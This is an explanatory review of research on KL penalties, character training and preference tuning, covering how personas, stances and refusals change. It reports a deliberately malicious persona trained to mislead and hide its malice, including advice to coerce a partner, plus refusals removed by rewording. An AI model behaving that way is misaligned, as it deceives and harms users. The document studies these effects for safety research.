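A model can score well on general questions and still be misaligned elsewhere, whichever prompts or tokens the developer chooses. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three other defences that reduced or eliminated misalignment on the usual tests. Some of the resulting models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training data. A test of a KL penalty should therefore include general questions that use the format or setting of the harmful examples, such as a question about boredom phrased as a request for medical advice.

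## Training a new character under a per-token penalty

Emergent misalignment is an unwanted side effect of harmful data, but developers also change a model's values on purpose. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use character training to give an assistant a chosen persona, a stable pattern of manner, values and self-description across conversations. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presented the first open version of the method. The training included a per-token KL penalty, and the models took on new personas, including a malicious one.

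### Eleven personas in three models

Maiya and colleagues started from three small models that their developers had already tuned as assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They trained each model to adopt 11 personas, one per run. Some personas mainly concern tone, such as "sarcastic" and "poetic". Others concern values, such as "loving", "flourishing" (which puts the good of humanity first) and "misaligned" (which is malicious).

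For each persona, the researchers wrote a constitution, usually a list of about ten first-person statements. The malicious constitution describes taking "a quiet pleasure in causing harm" and giving advice that sounds helpful but misleads.

The first stage of training used DPO. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions, and its answers became the preferred responses. The model in training answered the same prompts without a constitution, and its answers became the rejected ones. The loss had three parts:

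DPO loss (β = 0.1) − 0.1 · log-likelihood of the teacher's response + κ · per-token KL

The paper says only that the KL term was added "for stability". It doesn't give the term's strength (written here as κ) or the direction of the divergence, and it reports no run without the term.

The reference model in the DPO loss restrained training only weakly. The training library's documentation, OpenRLHF's *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)*, gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range for β, so 0.1 is the weakest typical setting. DPO's push on a pair of responses is proportional to σ(−β · gap), where the gap is how much more the log-probability of the preferred response has risen than that of the rejected one. At β = 0.1, the push falls to a tenth of its starting strength only when the gap reaches ln 19 / 0.1, or about 29 nats. That is large compared with the KL divergence of 2.65 nats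 needed to reverse a 95% stance, though the gap is not itself a KL divergence.

In the second stage, the model learned from its own reflections. With the constitution in its instructions, it wrote 10,000 answers to ten prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then removed the constitution from the instructions and fine-tuned the model on the answers and conversations. They describe no KL penalty for this stage.

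### Measuring which traits a model prefers

A model's description of its own personality is often a poor guide to how it behaves. Maiya and colleagues therefore measured revealed preferences, which are preferences inferred from choices:

1. They picked two traits at random from a list of 144 single words, such as "pedantic" and "supportive".
2. They told the model to adopt one of the two for the conversation, without revealing which.
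3. The model answered a real user's prompt.
4. GLM 4.5 Air judged which of the two traits the answer showed.

They repeated this 25,000 times for each model and persona, so each trait came up about 350 times. They then calculated Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, where a 400-point lead predicts about ten wins for every loss.

The loving and flourishing personas both made the models avoid traits such as arrogance. The flourishing persona put more weight on ethics and less on flattery, while the loving one was gentler and more contemplative. The malicious persona made the models more argumentative and less remorseful. Constitutions describe only the traits a model should have, so the models also learned to avoid opposing traits that nobody had listed.

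The three models' trait preferences became more similar after training with the loving constitution. The average correlation between their trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87.

However, this rise does not measure how far each model moved from its own starting point. A rank correlation is the cosine of the angle between two centred lists of ranks, so 0.44 corresponds to 64 degrees and 0.87 to about 30. Two models could close that gap by each moving 17 degrees toward each other, and each model's new ranking would still correlate at about 0.96 with its old one.

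The blogger mo made the missing comparison in a small replication, described in a post named *Open Character Training* after the paper. Mo trained sycophantic versions of Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The trait rankings before and after training correlated at 0.42 for the smaller model and 0.70 for the larger. Each model had only 2,000 comparisons, or about 28 per trait, and random error alone would bring the correlations below 1. But the gap between the two models suggests that the smaller one changed substantially.

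### How much changed in the penalised stage

The persona could have come mostly from the second stage, which apparently had no penalty. One of the paper's tests helps separate the effects of the two stages. The original model wrote an ordinary first answer, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more", which made it more likely to continue in the ordinary manner. A classifier guessed which of the 11 personas had written the second answer. Its F1 score combines the share of each persona's answers it identifies with how often its guesses are right, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random guessing would score about 0.09.

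| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Most of the change had therefore occurred by the end of DPO, which applied the penalty. The second stage made the persona more persistent, especially in Qwen. Lambert (2025), a co-author of the paper, likewise describes Qwen's original personality as harder to remove than Llama's or Gemma's in *Opening the black box of character training*. Lambert adds that character is easy to imprint, but that it is difficult to make the data match the developer's intentions.

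The researchers also tried to make the models drop their personas by adding one of eight instructions to each of 500 prompts, such as a request to ignore any role-play and respond naturally. Models that had only been told to adopt a persona often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activations, preserved the persona well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Character training was the most reliable on average, and its two stages together worked better than DPO alone.

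The model also remained fluent after training. GLM 4.5 Air compared pairs of answers for coherence, and the table shows how often the fully trained model won.

| Fully trained model against | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| DPO stage only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, so it may have favoured text resembling its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity.

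These results show that a KL penalty does not necessarily keep a persona in place. They provide little evidence about a penalty strong enough to compete with the training goal, because κ could have been tiny. The penalty's stated purpose was stability, which should help produce coherent answers, but we can't tell whether the penalty had this effect without a run that omits it.

### Manner and content

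Maiya and colleagues say that character training "changes manner over content". In one example, a user asks where to buy steroids. The original Llama replies "I can't help with that". The casual persona calls steroids "pretty serious stuff" and recommends a healthcare professional, and the poetic one talks about rivers carving stone. All the versions they show decline to name a seller. In another example, the poetic model compares the US population to rivers and autumn leaves but puts it at about 334 million, close to the original model's 332 million.

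The malicious persona is an exception. A user who has been arguing with a partner asks how to assert control in the relationship. The original Llama recommends listening, compromise and respect. After the DPO stage alone, the model advises rules that ensure "you always get your way" and tells the user not to worry about the partner's feelings. After both stages, it suggests making the partner feel guilty and withholding affection until the partner complies. The advice had already reversed in the DPO stage, the one with the penalty.

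General benchmarks support the same conclusion. TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions, and MMLU tests academic knowledge. The table gives percentage scores after both stages.

| Model | TruthfulQA, original | TruthfulQA, loving | TruthfulQA, malicious | MMLU, original | MMLU, loving | MMLU, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 | 67.4 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
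| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7 | 47.4 | 35.6 | 74.1 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 60.6 | 59.2 | 56.8 |

The malicious persona lowered TruthfulQA scores by 8 to 19 points. Maiya and colleagues suggest that this may be by design, since the constitution calls for misleading advice and many of the training answers were subtly wrong. The other personas, loving and flourishing, mostly had little or no effect on ability, as they conclude. However, both lowered Qwen's TruthfulQA score by about 7 points, several times the standard error, and raised its score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, by more than 10 points.

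Harmless-sounding personas can change content as well. When a user asked for help with an essay arguing that all music since the 20th century is objectively bad, the original Llama offered counterarguments, but the sycophantic version called the idea brilliant. Model size may matter. In the replication by mo, the sycophantic 8-billion-parameter model endorsed a user's claim that the Earth is flat, while the 70-billion-parameter model praised the user's curiosity but kept to the facts, changing its manner more than its content.

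Whether the content changes therefore seems to depend on the constitution's instructions and on the model. These examples give no evidence that the penalty preserved content while allowing manner to change.

After the DPO stage, the malicious model often sounded like an ordinary helpful assistant. It may have dropped its persona, or it may have been following its constitution's instruction to hide its malice. Maiya and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and neither the model's text nor a penalty on its token probabilities could show which is correct.

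The blogger mo also trained the sycophantic persona by reinforcement learning with a learned reward model. After the first run, the trait ranking's correlation with the original was 0.14, not statistically distinguishable from zero, though much of the change appeared to be a few repeated phrases. A later run raised the KL penalty to 0.1 and started from the original assistant. The repeated phrases disappeared, but the model never became sycophantic. Because both settings changed at once, this result doesn't show that the stronger penalty preserved the original persona, and mo attributes the failure to the reward model, which had learned to recognise style and gave no useful signal on the original assistant's answers.

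### Using the divergence to instil a character

A per-token divergence can also be the only training signal. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to match the token probabilities of a copy that had a constitution in its instructions.

Their aim was to make AI agents cautious with their own resources. People might then be able to pay even an agent with bad goals to cooperate, because a modest, reliable payment would appeal to it more than a risky rebellion. The constitution specifies how cautious to be with a utility function:

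u(x) = −exp(−0.01x), where x is a gain or loss in dollars

For a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, the average of exp(−0.01x) is 0.684. The flip is therefore worth −100 · ln 0.684, or about $38, to the agent, so it should prefer a sure $40. But it should also prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5, because the target is a degree of caution that still allows favorable gambles.

The teacher and the student are the same model. The teacher has the constitution c in its instructions, while the student sees only the user's prompt and has a small set of trainable weights. At each of 500 steps, the student writes 128 responses to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one. Each token receives the score

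rₜ = log [ π(yₜ | hₜ) / ρ(yₜ | c, hₜ) ]

where π is the student and ρ is now the teacher. Since the student wrote the token, rₜ averages to the reverse KL at that position. Training follows the gradient

average of rₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | hₜ)

and moves the weights against it. This makes tokens less likely where the student gives them more probability than the teacher does, and more likely where it gives them less. There is no other reward. Training holds rₜ fixed while computing the gradient, which avoids the problem that Shah and colleagues found when the plain log-ratio goes directly into the loss.

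Dhoot and colleagues tested the trained models on menus of gambles with numerical probabilities, which the training prompts did not contain. They also tested four other formats: choices within a longer document, choices that required a tool call, choices with probabilities given in words, and choices about how to split a budget. The table gives the share of choices that matched the utility function, for the best of 12 constitutions on each model. The divergence is the per-token average at the last training step.

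| Model | Final divergence from teacher | Menus, original | Menus, student | Menus, teacher | Other formats, original | Other formats, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.034 nats | 44% | 54% | 85% | 55% | 90% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.025 nats | 10% | 86% | 87% | 47% | 77% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.012 nats | 19% | 39% | 86% | 28% | 95% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.021 nats | 14% | 91% | 88% | 53% | 75% |

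All four students became much more cautious in the other formats, and the two Gemma students also became much more cautious on menus. The direction of the change depended on the teacher. When the researchers gave the teacher for Gemma-4-31B a constitution that favours risk, the student made the cautious choice on only 3% of menus, compared with 14% originally. A constitution about the curator of a small-town mineral museum left the rate close to the original, at 19%.

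So matching token probabilities can pass on a disposition that also applies to kinds of decision not in the training prompts. This supports the view that a KL penalty can preserve meaning. If the reference were the original model instead of the prompted teacher, the same gradient should pull a changed model back towards its old attitude to risk. But the conditions here were favourable, because training included no reward that conflicted with the divergence term, and every prompt concerned a decision under uncertainty, where attitudes to risk affect what the model writes.

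β alone determines little about the effect of DPO training. As a baseline, Dhoot and colleagues also trained each model by standard DPO on 600 pairs of cautious and risk-neutral answers, using the same β = 0.1 as Maiya and colleagues. This moved three of the four models by less than three percentage points on menus.

### A close match with a different disposition

A student could diverge little from its teacher and still behave differently. Qwen3.8-27B ended closest to its teacher but made the cautious choice on only 39% of menus, against the teacher's 86%. At 0.012 nats per token, a 512-token response, the longest allowed in training, accumulates about 6 nats, which is more than enough to reverse a stance. The paper doesn't report the divergence at the start of training, so this student may have been close to its teacher all along.

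A cleaner comparison is between two ways of wording the constitution. Half of the 12 constitutions describe what the agent is ("I am risk-averse"), and half describe what it does in a given situation. For Gemma-4-31B, teachers with either kind of constitution made the cautious choice on about 87% of menus, and their students ended with an average divergence of 0.023 nats per token on the training prompts. Despite this equal divergence, the students made the cautious choice 80% of the time with the first kind of constitution and 57% with the second.

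The best Gemma-4-31B student also learned to be cautious, but it was more cautious than its constitution describes. The constitution includes the line "I am risk-averse, not timid", and the teacher accepted the favourable gamble in all 64 items designed to test this, while the student rejected it in all 64. When the student had to split a budget between a safe option and a gamble, it put nothing into the gamble.

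Training also changed an attitude the researchers had not targeted. On all four models, the students became more likely on average to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. For Qwen3.8-27B, the share of such answers rose from 33% to between 68% and 78%, depending on the constitution. The mineral-museum constitution also raised it, to 53%, so part of the increase in that model came from the training method or from having any new persona, rather than from what the constitution said about risk.

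## Stances before and after tuning, and under rewording

One way to find out which stances a model has kept is to ask it about contested questions before and after tuning, and then to reword the questions. This is more direct than measuring divergence, because the size of a divergence does not show which stances were kept.

Suppose a model supports a carbon tax before tuning. If tuning preserves that stance, the model should still answer yes to both "Do you favour a carbon tax?" and "Should companies pay for each tonne of carbon they emit?" If tuning preserves only the usual reply to the first question, the answer to the second may change. This could happen if the second question is not among the training prompts, where the penalty applies.

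### A score for consistency

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of questions on which a model changes its answer after a rewording. But a model's sampled answers can differ even when the question stays the same. A better score subtracts this noise. Let p_w(s) be the probability that the model takes stance s when the question has wording w:

W = average over wordings w of Σₛ p_w(s)²

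C = average over pairs of different wordings w and v of Σₛ p_w(s) · p_v(s)

W is the chance that two answers to the same wording take the same stance, and C is the chance that answers to two different wordings do. The gap G = W − C measures how much the wording affects the stance. It equals the average of ½ Σₛ (p_w(s) − p_v(s))² over all pairs of different wordings w and v, where p_w(s) is the chance that an answer to wording w takes stance s. G is therefore zero only if every wording produces the same mix of stances.

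The table works this out for invented models that always either support or oppose the tax.

| Model | Support, usual wording | Support, reworded | W | C | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 90% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Tuned, keeps its stance only in the usual wording | 90% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Tuned, undecided | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tuned, reversed | 10% | 10% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |

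A paraphrase test can show that a model has a stable stance but not that tuning preserved it, because the reversed model is as consistent as the reference model. To check whether tuning preserved the stance, researchers also have to compare the tuned model's stance with the reference model's. They also need questions with the opposite meaning, because a model that agrees with everything would pass any test made only of paraphrases.

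### Stances through two stages of training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed record of stances during tuning. They applied supervised fine-tuning and then preference tuning to four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, and tested the models at regular intervals.

Their test contains 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The model's stance on a topic was the average of these probabilities. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

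Supervised fine-tuning changed stances quickly, even with datasets that weren't meant to teach values, and the direction depended on the dataset. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the neutral share of Llama 3B's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, most of it within the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the supportive share by 15 points. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Most of the neutral WildChat examples that the researchers sampled were refusals.

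Preference tuning on two popular datasets changed stances less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal, though on UltraFeedback one method raised support for climate action by 27 points. They attribute the generally small changes to the datasets, whose better and worse responses usually differ in style and seldom in stance. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers similarly found that most safety-related properties of Gemini come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. They warn against assuming that this holds for other models.

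To test preference tuning with a clearer signal, Bhatia and colleagues wrote pairs of responses to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained some models to prefer the supporting responses and others the opposing ones. The table shows the average rise in the favoured stance across the 11 topics for Llama 3B, in percentage points.

| Earlier supervised data | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
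|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Support | 0 | 42 | 17 |
| WildChat | Opposition | 5 | 49 | 1 |
| Alpaca | Support | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| Alpaca | Opposition | 36 | 27 | 2 |

PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which they used with a KL penalty. SimPO trains on pairs like DPO but has no reference model.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves earlier stances and suggest that the KL penalty is the reason. This fits the models tuned on WildChat but not those tuned on Alpaca, where PPO increased opposition more than DPO did on eight of the 11 topics. (The published changes for the Alpaca-tuned Qwen model are identical to Llama's in every cell, so one set is presumably a copying error, and it is unclear which model the numbers describe.)

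They also say that DPO moves only partway towards a stance that the starting model rarely takes. In the WildChat model, opposition to immigration rose by only 46 points, but opposition to abortion rose by 90, so it must have become the usual answer. The reference model in the loss did not prevent this.

### Methods with and without a reference model

It might seem surprising that SimPO, with no reference model to hold it back, moved stances less than DPO. Its loss for a better response y⁺ and a worse one y⁻ is

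−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) · log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) · log π(y⁻ | x) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a target margin. Bhatia and colleagues argue that SimPO stops changing the model once the better response leads by this margin. At their settings (β = 2 and γ = 0.5), though, the push on a pair falls only from 0.62 of its maximum, when the two responses have equal average log-probabilities per token, to 0.50 when the model reaches the margin. Changing γ also made little difference to the drift.

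A simpler explanation is the learning rate, which was 20 times higher for DPO than for SimPO or PPO. The training data also differed, since PPO used the model's own responses, scored by a separate reward model, while DPO and SimPO used the fixed pairs. SimPO also averages log-probabilities over the length of a response, while DPO adds them up. The order was different on UltraFeedback, where SimPO produced larger changes in support than DPO on all three topics in the paper's main comparison. These results therefore do not show what a reference model contributes. Running DPO with and without its reference terms, at the same learning rate, would be a fairer test.

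Bhatia and colleagues varied the penalty strength. With PPO, a strong penalty kept stances close to where they started and a weaker one allowed more drift, which is direct evidence that a KL penalty can limit changes in stance. For DPO, they write that a smaller β keeps the model closer to the reference. This is the reverse of the usual relationship described in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), so their DPO result is hard to interpret.

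All of these figures come from a single wording of each question. They measure how far stances moved, but not whether the old or new stances would stay the same if the questions were reworded.

### Value questions in other words, languages and formats

Current models seldom change a moral judgement because of wording alone. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested three frontier models on short clinical cases in which values conflict. GPT-5.2 rewrote the phrases that expressed each value, changing between 20% and 100% of the words. After this rewording, the tested models departed from their usual decision less than 9% of the time on average. They did so 3% of the time when they saw the same text again, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reversing the values changed far more decisions, so the models had not ignored these phrases.

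A smaller test had a similar result. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave matching verdicts on nine or ten out of ten pairs of reworded dilemmas. Ten pairs are too few to distinguish a model that never changes its verdict from one that changes it 20% of the time.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts of four models. The models also disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% of dilemmas when nothing changed, so most of those flips may have been noise. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. These retellings also dropped the forum's own vocabulary,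 and a third-person account may give a different impression of who is asking, so they are not pure paraphrases.

The answer format mattered even more. On a set of 1,200 cases, only 67.6% of verdicts agreed when the researchers moved the instructions or asked for the explanation before the verdict. They had balanced this set across the possible verdicts, which probably gave extra weight to ambiguous cases, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 7.5%. It does suggest that results from a single format can reflect a habit of answering rather than a stance.

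Evidence on translation is mixed. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online test, to five models in English, Spanish and French. On the economic axis, GPT-3.5 moved right, from −5.65 in English to −0.87 in French, while the newer GPT-5.2 moved left, from −5.71 to −7.43. Four to five of the ten pairwise rankings of the models reversed between English and another language.

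A bad translation could produce such differences, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated the test with independent machine translations. They again found 12 of the 13 shifts that had not depended on a few particular statements. Every model still stayed on the economic left in all three languages, so whether the models count as consistent depends on how finely one sorts their stances.

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, gave 15 models 239 statements from European voting guides and checked whether each stance held up under six tests, including three paraphrases, a negation and a reversed order of answers. Only six models passed more than half of the tests on average. Most of the 15 were small, so the low pass rate does not contradict the better results for frontier models. They excluded unstable models before comparing stances across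 five languages, and found few differences.

Models also answer inconsistently on questions unrelated to values. According to *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), they give more than one answer to 15% to 30% of ordinary benchmark questions when the wording varies. A changed answer to a question about euthanasia may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to prompts.

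### Fragility before and after tuning

A tuned model that changes its stance under rewording may have inherited the problem from its reference model. In that case the penalty didn't cause the problem, since even a perfect copy of the reference model would have it. To find what tuning added, researchers have to calculate G for both models on the same questions and subtract the reference model's value from the tuned model's.

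The closest thing to such a comparison is an older study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), which tested base models and their tuned versions on about 8,000 questions, including paraphrases. The base models were generally more consistent, though Llama 3 appeared to be an exception on paraphrases. The tuned models' consistency also varied by topic. Tuned Llama 3 gave consistent answers about women's rights but very inconsistent ones about euthanasia, while its base version was about equally consistent on both.

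Part of the base models' advantage may come from spreading probability more evenly across answers. Moore and colleagues used a relative of KL divergence to measure how much the answer probabilities changed. If rewording moves a base model from 55% "yes" to 45%, its most likely answer flips but the measured change is tiny. A tuned model that moves from 95% to 5% also flips its answer, but the measured change is about 100 times as large. G has the same property, so a comparison should also count how often the most likely answer changes.

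Studies of other kinds of questions disagree about whether tuning makes models more or less consistent under rewording. *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (2024) reports that tuning raised consistency on paraphrased factual prompts from 75.5% to 80.1% in a T5 model but lowered it from 76.2% to 72.2% in a Falcon model. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports that conventionally tuned models were often more sensitive to rewording than their base models.

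*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that the prompt and fine-tuning each affected a model's score on political questions, and that the effect of fine-tuning depended on the prompt. A researcher who used a single prompt could therefore over- or underestimate how far tuning had moved a stance. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values models expressed when they gave 5, 10 or 20 arguments. Preference tuning made these values more consistent on everyday dilemmas but had no reliable effect on their consistency on survey questions.

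Tuning can also produce a new stance that persists under rewording. Weeber and colleagues used DPO to train two models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, to give left-wing or right-wing responses to 10,000 statements from English-language party manifestos. The training answers only expressed agreement or disagreement. The models' stances moved almost equally in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The short opinionated texts they wrote on request also moved in the intended direction, although nearly all remained left of centre.

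This is good evidence that DPO changed the models' stances and not just their replies to familiar prompts. It is also evidence against the idea that a reference model limits training to changes in wording. Weeber and colleagues did not compare penalty strengths, so their results do not show whether a stronger penalty would have preserved the old stances equally well in all five languages.

### Refusals of reworded requests

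Safety training can fail when someone rewords a request, partly because refusals depend heavily on a few opening tokens. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), rewording harmful requests removed about 20% of refusals in a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters and about 8% in the 27-billion-parameter version. On a smaller set of requests, however, the larger model lost about 24% of its refusals, with a wide margin of error.

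When rewording removed a refusal, the answer was usually still not harmful. On the main set, the share of responses that a safety classifier judged harmful rose by only 0.4 percentage points in the largest model and by at most 2.6 points in any of the five sizes. Rewording seems to have removed explicit refusals more readily than the caution behind them, although the classifier may have missed some harmful responses.

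*Mood Matters* (2026) separates the effect of a request's grammatical form from the effect of its meaning. The forms that led to the most refusals of harmful requests also led to the most refusals of harmless ones, at 25% to 30%, so some refusals depend on familiar phrasing. But when the researchers suppressed the internal signal linked to grammatical form, they got harmful answers in only 8% of cases, which suggests that a separate signal of harmful meaning usually caused the model to keep refusing.

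### An experiment on penalty strength

No published study appears to vary the strength of a penalty and then test the resulting stances under rewording. Bhatia and colleagues varied the strength but did not test rewording. *The Alignment Paradox* trained Mistral-7B by DPO at three values of β and found more confident false answers as β fell, but did not test paraphrases. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) treats a weaker penalty as one form of "post-training pressure" and examines whether prompts can still steer a model towards different perspectives.

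The missing experiment would not require new methods:

1. Choose 500 contested questions and write ten versions of each. People should confirm that the versions ask the same thing. Add an eleventh version with the opposite meaning as a control.
2. Use five versions of each question in training and reserve the other five for testing.
3. Train copies of one model to favour a particular stance on each question, with penalties ranging from zero to very strong. Keep the data, learning rate and number of steps the same, and repeat each run with different random seeds.
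4. Sample 30 answers to each version from the reference model and every tuned model, and classify their stances.
5. Measure the change in stance separately for the training versions and the reserved ones, and calculate G for every model.

Step 4 would need 165,000 answers per model, fewer than the 516,240 that Weeber and colleagues collected per model and language. When calculating W, the researchers should never compare an answer with itself. With only five answers per version, that mistake would raise an undecided model's average W from 0.50 to 0.60 and make the model falsely appear fragile.

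Suppose that tuning without a penalty makes the favoured stance 40 percentage points more common on every version of a question. If a strong penalty reduces that rise to 10 points on the training versions and 12 on the reserved ones, it has largely preserved the model's original stance. If the rise is 10 points on the training versions but 35 on the reserved ones, the penalty has mostly preserved the replies to the versions used in training.

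Researchers should also compare each penalised model with an unpenalised checkpoint that has reached the same reward, to rule out slower learning as the explanation.

A second set of runs could reward only short answers. Shortening an answer doesn't require changing its stance, so any change in stance would be a side effect. A penalty that prevents stance changes in these runs but not in the first set would protect against accidental changes while still allowing those the reward favors.

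## What changes inside a model after preference tuning

A model can reach the same answer in a different way after tuning, so even a careful test of its stances may miss the change. Researchers look for such changes by comparing the model's internal activations before and after tuning. Some features, such as those that separate true statements from false ones, stay almost the same, while others, such as those behind refusals, change more. In one experiment, a model tuned with a weak KL penalty still learned a harmful disposition, but the penalty hid it.

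### Comparing activations

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector, and updates that vector layer by layer. The vector at a given layer is the activation, written h here. To find how a model represents truth, researchers can average its activations over two groups of statements and subtract:

v = mean of h on true statements − mean of h on false statements

This gives a difference direction. A probe uses such a direction, or one fitted to labelled examples, to classify new statements. If the probe classifies them accurately, the activations contain the information needed to tell them apart.

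Researchers then compare the directions from two models. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions align, from 1 (identical) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). Probe transfer measures whether they make the same predictions on new data.

A third measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the activations at a layer without singling out any property. Let X and Y contain the two models' activations, with one row per token and each column's average subtracted:

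CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) interprets a score of 1 as no change, but rotating all of a model's activations together would also give a score of 1, because CKA depends only on how the tokens' vectors relate to one another.

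None of these measures shows that a model uses a property. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b. The model's preference for "yes" over "no" is 2a, and b records whether the text is in French. A probe can read the language perfectly from b, but changing b never changes the answer.

Causal tests change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to an activation h. Ablation removes the part of h that lies along v. Activation patching replaces some activations with those from another run or another model. Steering shows that a direction can affect the output, but adding a large multiple may produce activations that never occur naturally. Ablation is a better test of whether the model normally depends on the direction.

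*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the gap between a probe reading a signal and the model using it. The paper fitted probes for whether a prompt comes from a test. In OLMo models, the probe directions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reasoning training were almost identical (cosine of at least 0.998). The base models' directions were less similar to these, at 0.72 for 7 billion parameters and 0.83 for 32 billion. Tuning made the signal easier to read, but its correlation with whether the model mentioned being tested never exceeded 0.15.

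### How DPO reduced toxic text

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, gave an influential early account of how tuning can change behaviour without removing the components behind it. They trained a probe on GPT-2 medium's activations to recognise toxic comments, with 94% accuracy. They then looked for the neurons that push the model toward toxic text. In each layer, a block of neurons adds the following to the activation:

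Σ mᵢ · vᵢ, with mᵢ = g(kᵢ · h), summed over all neurons i

The key vector kᵢ determines how active neuron i is, and the value vector vᵢ is what the neuron adds when active. The function g leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe. Many of them made insults and swear words more likely. Subtracting one of these vectors from the final activation lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

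DPO training on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the model's toxicity score to 0.208. Yet every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the toxic value vectors were still there. Many small changes in earlier layers together moved the activations away from the toxic neurons' key vectors, which made those neurons less active.

Much of this movement came from nearly inactive neurons. The function g gives these neurons a slightly negative output instead of zero, so moving their value vectors in one direction moves the activation slightly in the opposite direction, and thousands of these small movements add up.

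To check this account, Lee and colleagues made seven toxic key vectors ten times as long. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, close to its original value, with no loss of fluency. This shows that the toxic neurons still worked after DPO. The close match with the original score is less informative, because lengthening a key vector tenfold also makes its neuron about ten times as active when it fires.

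Later work confirmed that DPO barely changes the weights but revised the explanation of how it reduces toxicity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the experiment in GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They ran each original model with its 256 most toxic neurons set to the average activations those neurons had after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2% in Gemma-2-2B, which suggests that DPO doesn't work mainly by quieting these neurons.

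The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Between 52% and 58% of neurons reduced the toxic part of the activation, and the others increased it. Some of the neurons that reduced it pointed away from toxicity and had become more active. Patching all the neurons that reduced it lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as much in the other two models. Patching could beat DPO because it left out the neurons whose shifts worked against the reduction.

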